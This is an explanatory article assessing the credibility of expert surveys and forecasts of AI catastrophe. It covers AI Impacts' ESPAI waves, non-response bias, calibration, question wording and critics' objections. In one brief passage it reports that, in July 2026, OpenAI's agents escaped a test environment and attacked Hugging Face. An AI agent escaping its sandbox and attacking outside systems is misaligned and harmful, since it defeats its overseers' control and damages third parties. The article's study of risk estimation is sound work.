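# How credible are expert surveys and forecasts of AI risk?

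## What kinds of expert judgement are used as evidence about AI risk?

Expert surveys and forecasts of AI risk estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause serious harm, how bad that harm would be, and how soon it might come. The harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to human extinction. Some researchers send questionnaires to people who publish on AI. Others convene panels of specialists, run forecasting competitions or build mathematical models. Campaigners, companies and officials cite the resulting numbers when they argue over how tightly to regulate AI.

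*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in October 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The survey measures researchers' opinions. It is harder to tell whether those opinions are also evidence about the future, and most of the dispute over these numbers is about that.

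### Why the subject leans on judgement

For a few global hazards, such as eruptions and impacts, geologists and astronomers can work out a rough annual rate from records of past events. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Their review first appeared in 2020, and researchers have since built more elaborate models of AI risk, but those models also take many of their inputs from experts. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to the review, notes that the worst catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

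American regulators' 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a nuclear meltdown without needing a record of many meltdowns. Its analysts broke a meltdown into failures of pumps, valves and operators and put a probability on each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this approach transfers poorly to AI. The approach assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody listed. Many forecasts also concern systems that nobody can test because they do not exist yet.

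Jackson and colleagues sort the available data into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. The first two leave gaps. A benchmark (a standard test of an AI system's abilities) indicates whether a capability exists, but not how often people would misuse it or with what result. Incident databases often omit whether AI played any part in an attack. Experts can fill these gaps, but they need the other two kinds of data to form an informed view.

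In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many expert elicitations on climate and energy, warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. Morgan is more doubtful the more outcomes depend on individual and social behaviour. A machine-learning researcher knows how to train a model, but whether that model contributes to a catastrophe also depends on governments, criminals and competing firms, and it isn't obvious who can predict the combined result.

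The reply is that some decisions must be made before better evidence is available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. It concludes that rough and contested expert probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is an option. Morgan accepts a version of this in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), arguing that people should turn to elicitation only when the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. These arguments support asking experts, but they do not show that the answers are accurate.

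### What a probability means here

Probabilities of AI catastrophe are degrees of belief. When a doctor says that 70% of patients survive an operation, the number normally summarises past operations. *Subjective degree of belief*, from Understanding Uncertainty, gives the contrasting example of the surgeon who performed the first heart transplant and gave his patient a 70% chance of survival. He had no earlier operations to count, so he could only be expressing how confident he was.

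*Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the classic analysis of degrees of belief in terms of betting. A person who believes something to degree 0.7 regards 70 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is true. A person's degrees of belief must also be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 10% to extinction from AI this century and 5% to extinction from any cause has made a mistake, since the second event includes the first. A bettor could sell her a £1 ticket on the first for 10 pence, buy one on the second from her for 5 pence, and profit whatever happened. The analysis is hard to apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

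*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating expert probabilities as starting points to be updated as evidence comes in. For example, if an expert gives a 10% probability to the claim that a system can carry out some dangerous task, the odds are 1 to 9. If a test then produces a result that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. The starting figure soon stops mattering when there is plenty of evidence, but when there is little, it largely determines the answer, so two careful people who start with very different figures can still disagree widely.

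Numerical probabilities can look falsely precise, but they expose disagreements that words like "likely" and "unlikely" can hide. Morgan reports that when members of a senior scientific committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on such words, the lowest probability that "likely" could cover differed between members by a factor of ten thousand.

### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

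Research on expert views of AI risk often summarises many answers with a median or a mean. The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so half the respondents gave a lower answer and half gave a higher one. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, and a few very high answers can raise it a lot.

The second kind of evidence is forecasts graded against events. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events she gives a 20% chance should happen. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Squaring the difference gives forecasters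 a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she says so, and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 if she exaggerates to 100%.

Calibration differs from accuracy, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits to the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which five will happen, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another who gives 90% to the five that happen and 10% to the rest is miscalibrated, because her 90% events always happen, yet she scores 0.01.

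Neither measure helps much in judging forecasts of rare events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, so a tenfold disagreement changes the score by less than 0.0001. Forecasts of human extinction could not be scored if it happened, because nobody would be alive to score them.

### Four ways of collecting judgement

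An *expert survey* is a questionnaire sent to many people in a field, who usually answer once and without discussion. The 2023 study above belongs to a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. A good survey can show how opinion varies across a profession and how it changes over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The case for treating the average answer as a forecast is weaker. Beard and colleagues set out the usual "wisdom of crowds" argument, in which individual errors cancel out. This requires respondents to judge independently and lean at least slightly towards the truth. Collecting more replies does not remove errors that the whole profession shares.

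*Structured elicitation* is a formal procedure for getting probabilities from a panel of experts, usually a small one, often with training, discussion and test questions. Morgan illustrates it by asking a colleague how long a drive to the airport could take. The colleague first gives a maximum of 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight, and after more questions he raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for a best estimate only at the end, because people who start from one tend to stay too close to it. This care is warranted because people's ranges were generally too narrow in the 21 studies he cites, which covered more than 10,000 questions.

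Panels often add rounds of revision. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and answer again. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) lets them argue directly before they give final estimates in private. Readers can learn from either method what informed people think after hearing objections, and why. Neither method measures how common a view is among experts. Morgan picks experts to cover the main schools of thought, so the share of a panel holding some view is not evidence of its share in the field.

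In a *forecasting tournament or panel*, participants put probabilities on many questions with set dates, and the organisers score the answers as the outcomes become known. Participants include domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the best-known example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Of the four methods, only tournaments have a built-in track record. However, the questions that resolve soon are seldom the ones people care about most, and skill at answering them may not carry over. Beard and colleagues note that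 superforecasters' advantage shrank markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead.

A *model-based forecast* is a calculation from data and stated assumptions. Some models extend a trend. Others multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that someone builds a dangerous system, the chance that it escapes control if built, and the chance of catastrophe if it escapes. If these probabilities are 40%, 20% and 10%, the result is 0.8%. Doubling each one raises the result eightfold, to 6.4%. Models are especially useful because critics can see which step to dispute, but the result is no more objective than the inputs. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates, made with the same simple model, of the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. The estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

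A model-based forecast of AI risk can itself rest on structured elicitation, because its inputs are often opinions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI assistance changes each step of an attack. A companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used human experts for only one of its scenarios and used language models in place of a human panel for the others.

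### From a question to a policy claim

In a hypothetical survey, a team emails 2,000 AI researchers and asks, "What is the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050?" Of the 400 who reply, 120 say 1%, 100 say 5%, 100 say 10% and 80 say 50%.

The word "catastrophe" can introduce the first error, because respondents may have extinction in mind, or a financial crash. Studies define the term, but differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts and defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their panel gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. Forecasting tournaments cited in the same paper set the bar at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of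 that gap may come from the difference in definitions.

Surveys can also suffer from non-response bias, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In the invented survey, 180 of the 400 respondents, or 45%, gave at least 10%. If only 15% of the 1,600 people who ignored the email would have done so, the true share among all 2,000 is 21%. Emailing more people would not fix this. In addition, some of the 80 respondents who wrote 50% may have meant that they had no idea.

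The result also depends on how the answers are combined. The median here is 5% and the mean is 14%, and both are correct. Combining answers to several questions is even more error-prone because, as Beard and colleagues point out, multiplying the group's median answers can give a result far from the group's median conclusion. For example, three experts might put the chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives at 90%, 50% and 5%, and the chance of extinction if it does at 50%, 2% and 40%. Their own overall risks are 45%, 1% and 2%, with a median of 2%, but multiplying the two median answers (50% and 40%) gives 20%.

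A journalist can accurately report that the typical expert sees a 5% risk, that experts on average put the risk at 14%, or that nearly half put it at 10% or more. All three statements describe the same set of answers, though few readers will guess this, and few will be told that four in five of the people invited to take the survey did not reply.

The last step is the claim that the government must act because the risk is unacceptable. This goes beyond any survey answer because it also requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable and what would have to be given up to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues take this step in their discussion, writing that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Elsewhere they caution that their averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that small changes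 to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They also warn against adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks that reached that line. The panel didn't estimate the chance of at least one of these catastrophes happening. If the risks were independent, it would be 85% or more, but if they mostly overlap, it could be little above the 21.5% that the panel gave to dangerous AI capabilities alone.

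### Five tests

William Sutherland and Mark Burgman observe in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that policymakers use expert opinion as if it were data, and argue that it deserves the same scrutiny. For AI risk, the path just described suggests five tests.

1. Whom did the researchers ask, and who answered? A survey needs a defined population and a check on the people who stayed silent. A panel needs the main opposing views in the room.
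2. What did they ask? The event, the date and any assumed conditions should be clear enough that two respondents with the same beliefs would give the same number.
3. How did they combine the answers? The spread matters as well as the median or mean, and anyone should be able to redo the sum another way.
4. How have earlier forecasts by these people, or by this method, turned out? Nothing inside a single survey can settle this. It takes other questions, with known outcomes.
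5. How did the authors, and those who quoted them, report the result? The definition, the uncertainty and the number of respondents should survive the trip into the headline.

Which tests matter most depends on the claim someone uses the number to support. The fourth test is necessary for claims about what AI will do, but not for claims about what AI researchers believe.

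## Do surveys of AI researchers represent the field?

Most claims about what AI researchers think of catastrophic risk are based on ESPAI, a survey series that Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run four times since 2016. For an earlier paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 to learn how opinion was distributed, since some people took superintelligence seriously and others dismissed it as science fiction. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050, but the poll is now of historical interest.

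### How AI Impacts runs the survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and it kept the same six venues in 2024. The team looks up the email addresses of people who published there in a recent year and writes to each one individually. Critics can therefore check who was eligible, and enthusiasts can't recruit their friends, as they could through a shared link.

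AI Impacts keeps its survey invitation vague to keep people from opting in or out because of their views on AI catastrophe, according to its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025 to answer critics. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. To raise the response rate, the team sends an advance notice and many reminders, and it pays respondents (about $50 each in 2023). Before launch, test respondents talk through what they think each question means.

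Software assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which keeps the questionnaire short and lets the team compare answers to different questions on the same topic. For example, each respondent sees only one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version adds a limit of a hundred years. Another question asks respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers), the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Wording affects some answers, especially predicted dates.

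| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Main risk results | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above the 2023 rate | "Extremely bad" outcome: median 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | "Extremely bad" outcome: median 5%; 48% of respondents gave at least 10% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | "Extremely bad" outcome: median 5%. Extinction or disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2047 |
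| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment: median 10%, mean 18.3% | 2042 |

AI Impacts first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059 and later recalculated it. The questions have hardly changed between waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the series is better evidence of change over time than unrelated polls would be.

The medians don't show how much respondents disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares chatbots' answers with those of human researchers, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 human answers to the general extinction question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Optimism and concern also overlapped. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 wave, reports that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from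 superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest survey wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 wave.

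The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. The sample's makeup may also have changed, since the response rate fell by a third.

Reports of the 2024 wave also give quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, meaning that a quarter of the answers were 1% or less and another quarter were 25% or more. These figures probably come from the extinction question with its three versions pooled. Portfolio reports 1,489 answers in that pool, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. Those shares imply a median of about 10% and an upper quartile of about 25%, as reported. The match is likely but not certain, because Portfolio's figures do not settle the lower quartile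 and the general version on its own also had a median of 10%. The pooled median is also fragile, since it would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%.

*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median, mean and number of answers. The agreement between the two outlets is some reassurance, though both were summarising the same release.

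The results were 21 months old when they appeared. Grace described them as "coming soon" in the FAQ, which the AI Impacts blog dates to 31 October 2025, almost a year before publication. Opinion can change a lot in 21 months. The forecast date for HLMI shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which were little more than a year apart.

AI systems have also improved since the 2024 wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of software task, in human working time, that the best system completes 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace it would grow roughly eightfold in 21 months. The 2024 wave is therefore a poor guide to what researchers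 think now, and a headline from autumn 2026 that reports its results in the present tense presents old views as current.

The delay does less damage to the comparison between waves, which depends on when people answered, not on when AI Impacts published. The delay also has one advantage, because later events cannot explain the respondents' concern. According to SMARTmania, the debate intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and again in September, when the head of Anthropic called for slower development. The respondents had answered long before then.

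### What the people who did not answer could change

Suppose AI Impacts invites 100 researchers and 15 reply. Six of the 15, or 40%, are "concerned", meaning they put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. How many of the original 100 are concerned?

If a survey invites 100 researchers and 15 respond, 6 of whom are concerned about AI risk, the share of all 100 who are concerned could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The low end assumes that none of the 85 who did not respond are concerned, and the high end assumes that all of them are. Inviting 20,000 people instead of 100 does not narrow this range if the response rate stays at 15%.

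To get a narrower range, someone has to assume how a person's opinion affects the chance of replying. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 100 would contain 25 concerned researchers, of whom 6 replied (24%), and 75 others, of whom 9 replied (12%). The true share would be 25%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 18%. In general, if *s* is the concerned share of respondents and *k* is the number of times likelier a concerned person is to reply, the true share is

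*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

Unconcerned researchers could instead have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely, *k* would be ½ and the true share would be 57%.

In the 2023 wave, 38% to 51% of respondents were concerned, depending on the question. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, the share among everyone invited would be 23% to 35%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 17% to 26%. For the share to be as low as 10%, they would have to be between five and ten times as likely to reply. In that case, more than half of the concerned researchers invited would have filled in the questionnaire, compared with at most about one in ten of the others.

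That would be a very large difference for an invitation that does not mention risk. So even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, a substantial minority of published AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, but the claim that *half* of them do depends on respondents closely resembling nonrespondents. This matters even more for the 2024 wave, where 51% of respondents gave at least 10% but only a tenth of those invited replied. Without assumptions about the nonrespondents, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply, it would be 34%.

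In 2023, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for a large number of people who had not replied to its survey. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who replied expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of those invited, so the effect on the totals is small. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. Those who replied gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the group's underrepresentation lowers the reported risk. This check is indirect, because AI Impacts could look up nonrespondents' gender or university but not their opinions of AI risk.

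### The critics and Grace's replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist perspective. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes critically about campaigns over AI risk, has made similar arguments. Between them they object to the response rate, to the number of people who answered the extinction question, to the source of the money and to the team's links with effective altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and parts of it treat AI catastrophe as a priority.)

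Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. She cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This shows that AI Impacts did a competent job, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

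A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a short illustrated summary, argued that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who did. Another commenter replied that this did not show how large the bias was, and that it affects comparisons between questions less. If the same people are missing from every question, the survey can still show which risks researchers find more serious.

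The FAQ's argument about when people drop out is stronger than its argument about normal response rates. Only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see just three pages before they have to answer something, and extinction first comes up on the third, so few people can have left because they disliked the extinction questions. Any large bias must come from people who decide whether to take part when they read the email, because they recognise the team, remember an earlier wave or have no patience with long-range predictions. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high. In the example above, that would be 8.5 of the 85. If none of them were concerned and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents,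 the concerned share would fall from 40% to about 37%.

Nearly all respondents to the 2023 survey answered the questions about extinction, contrary to the objection that only a few did. Across all versions, 97% answered one of the two types of question that mention extinction, and 95% answered the other. A reader who looks only at the version with the hundred-year limit will wrongly conclude that most people skipped the subject, because only about a quarter of respondents saw that version. The rest saw one of two others. Grace also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and the 5% who skipped the later question were the least concerned of all. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

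The links to effective altruism and to the AI safety community (people whose main work is preventing AI catastrophe) are harder to dismiss. Grace accepts that members of this community are probably more likely to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But she replies that there are not many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Invitations with different logos and affiliations also got similar response rates.

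Her best evidence comes from the other end of that scale. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among people who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little" (the questionnaire's examples include "I can't remember thinking about this"). People who have hardly thought about superhuman AI did not fill in a fifteen-minute questionnaire out of fear of it, so activists are not the reason the median is as high as 5%.

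Even respondents who had hardly thought about AI catastrophe may differ from researchers who had thought just as little about it and did not reply. The less respondents had thought about the subject, the better evidence they are against activist bias, but the less informative their estimates are about the actual risk. Grace calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. In her view, they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey can do that even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

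Scientific American also published computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection to how the survey frames the issue. The FAQ partly addresses this by explaining that half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, even as an example. But the team still chooses the questions, and a group that worries about extinction will naturally ask about it.

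Grace writes that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to shade the results to please donors. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias if the team wanted biased results. This is a persuasive argument against deliberate distortion, but a group can favour a conclusion without being paid to. The AI Impacts website lists the survey alongside a blog post called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes", and the title of the 2024 results describes AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The group has published open-source code for a reanalysis of the 2023 wave, and its convictions can't change how the software assigns questions, but they could still affect which results it puts in the title.

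The respondents also have a professional stake in AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It isn't clear which way that would push the risk figures, because a researcher who expects AI to become extremely powerful may expect both more good and more harm from it.

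### Who counts as the field

Even with a perfect response rate, a survey would describe only the people invited to take it. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 wave, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This gap is serious because these researchers know the most about the newest systems. They also have the largest financial stake in them.

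Palisade Research's interviews with AI company insiders are useful for the reasons people give, but they can't show how common those reasons are inside the companies. The non-profit has released conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, one of them put the chance of human extinction at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented and that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say.

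O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for a study published in 2025 and appeared to find much less concern. They asked an open question about what worried people most. RAI UK's summary of the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, reports that only 3% named existential risk, which did not make the top ten. Malicious use came up in 11% of answers, misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and jobs in 7%.

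The data don't support a claim that strong, because someone can put a 10% chance on human extinction and still name misinformation first, since it is already happening. ESPAI respondents showed much the same order of concerns when asked about them directly. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Both surveys suggest that researchers worry more about misinformation than about runaway AI, but only ESPAI asked how likely a catastrophe was.

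Grace argues that her method is better than that of O'Donovan's team, and she is mostly right. Only about 4% of the people O'Donovan's team invited responded, and 3% of those respondents named existential risk. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 0.1% to 96%. Grace also says that the team reported no attempt to measure non-response bias, chose whom to invite in a way outsiders can't check, and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. The last criticism needs care, because AI Impacts itself removed 23% of the replies to its 2024 wave. It had a clear reason, since those people should not have been on the list, but outsiders need to know the reason for the exclusions in both surveys.

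Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts which ideas from AI safety research they knew and how they responded to common arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts fell into two broad groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. A sample of 111 is too small to show how large each group is in the profession, but that was not the survey's main purpose. The link between familiarity and concern has at least two possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. The link also fits poorly with ESPAI's results, in which people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same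 median as everyone else.

In October 2026 the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and the results made headlines in several countries. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, and took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Every ESPAI wave since 2016 had already pointed to such unease, but the support for slowing down may be new. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, 34% of respondents preferred a slower pace over the next five years, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one.

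A majority among 103 people is weak evidence of a majority in the field. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random and all of them had replied, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so a result of 55% would be compatible with anything from 45% to 65%. The gap between the two surveys may well reflect a shift in opinion after the incidents of summer 2026, but it could equally come from the wording, or from whom Cybernews approached and who agreed to answer. Separating these explanations would require asking the ESPAI population the ESPAI question again.

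## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

People drawn from the same population can give very different answers to questions that look the same. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, the forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, meaning machines that are better than humans at every task, by 2047. When the question was instead when machines would be able to take over every human *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116.

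### Two dates for nearly the same event

An occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, operates and talks to relatives. If machines can do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than people, little of the job is left for a human. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Full automation should therefore become possible by the time HLMI arrives, or very soon afterwards.

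Sandkühler and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. It is unlikely to be a fluke, because it was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. It also appears earlier in the forecast, where respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 but of full automation only by 2037. Measured from 2023, the wait at both points was three to four times as long under the occupation question as under the HLMI question.

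The questions differed in two other ways that might matter. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the full-automation question may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The full-automation question also came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

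In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep machines out of at least one job, even though they were told to ignore adoption. He would take 2047 as the researchers' actual belief and use 2116 only for comparison with other waves of the survey. He mainly argues that machines are unlikely to outperform people at everything for seven decades while human jobs remain. This argument shows that the two dates conflict, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

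A third set of answers gives the earlier date some support. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the 93 years for full automation. This is only a rough check, because it covers one area at a time and assumes a constant pace.

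### Asking for a year or for a probability

The HLMI date combines answers to two versions of the question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within each of three periods, such as 10 or 20 years.

Both formats measure the same beliefs, so a researcher who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years should give it slightly more than 50% within 20. But the people who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Counting from 2023, AI Impacts would have reported a date of about 2040 if it had asked only for years and about 2057 if it had asked only for probabilities.

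One possible reason the answers differ is that people are more likely to take the technology's arrival for granted when asked for the year in which its chance reaches 50%. When asked for the chance that it arrives within ten years, they can write a small number and go to the next question. The survey doesn't test this explanation.

The change between waves is more reliable than either date. The combined forecast in 2022 was that HLMI was 37 years away, and even the question format that produced the later dates in 2023 put it closer than that. Readers can be fairly confident that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, even without knowing which format best describes their expectations.

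### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public for its 2023 report on the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, such as a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

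The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. A box that asks for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 99, and a list containing one-in-ten-million events suggests that much smaller numbers are reasonable. The lower answer isn't obviously more sensible. A 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 is roughly 1 in 1.2 billion a year, and at that rate humanity could expect to last more than a billion years.

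Percentages from the public are not very stable either. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online study of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was again 5%. But Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier survey of its own in which the median estimate for extinction from AI alone, by 2100, was around 15%. The samples differed, but a narrower event should not be three times as likely as the broader one that includes it.

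Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the "1 in X" result does little to undermine ESPAI. She says someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how that person would arrive at 5%. This fits Rethink Priorities' survey, in which the most common answer was about 1%. But the college graduates' answers suggest that the format may also help to create a number for people who have no settled one in mind.

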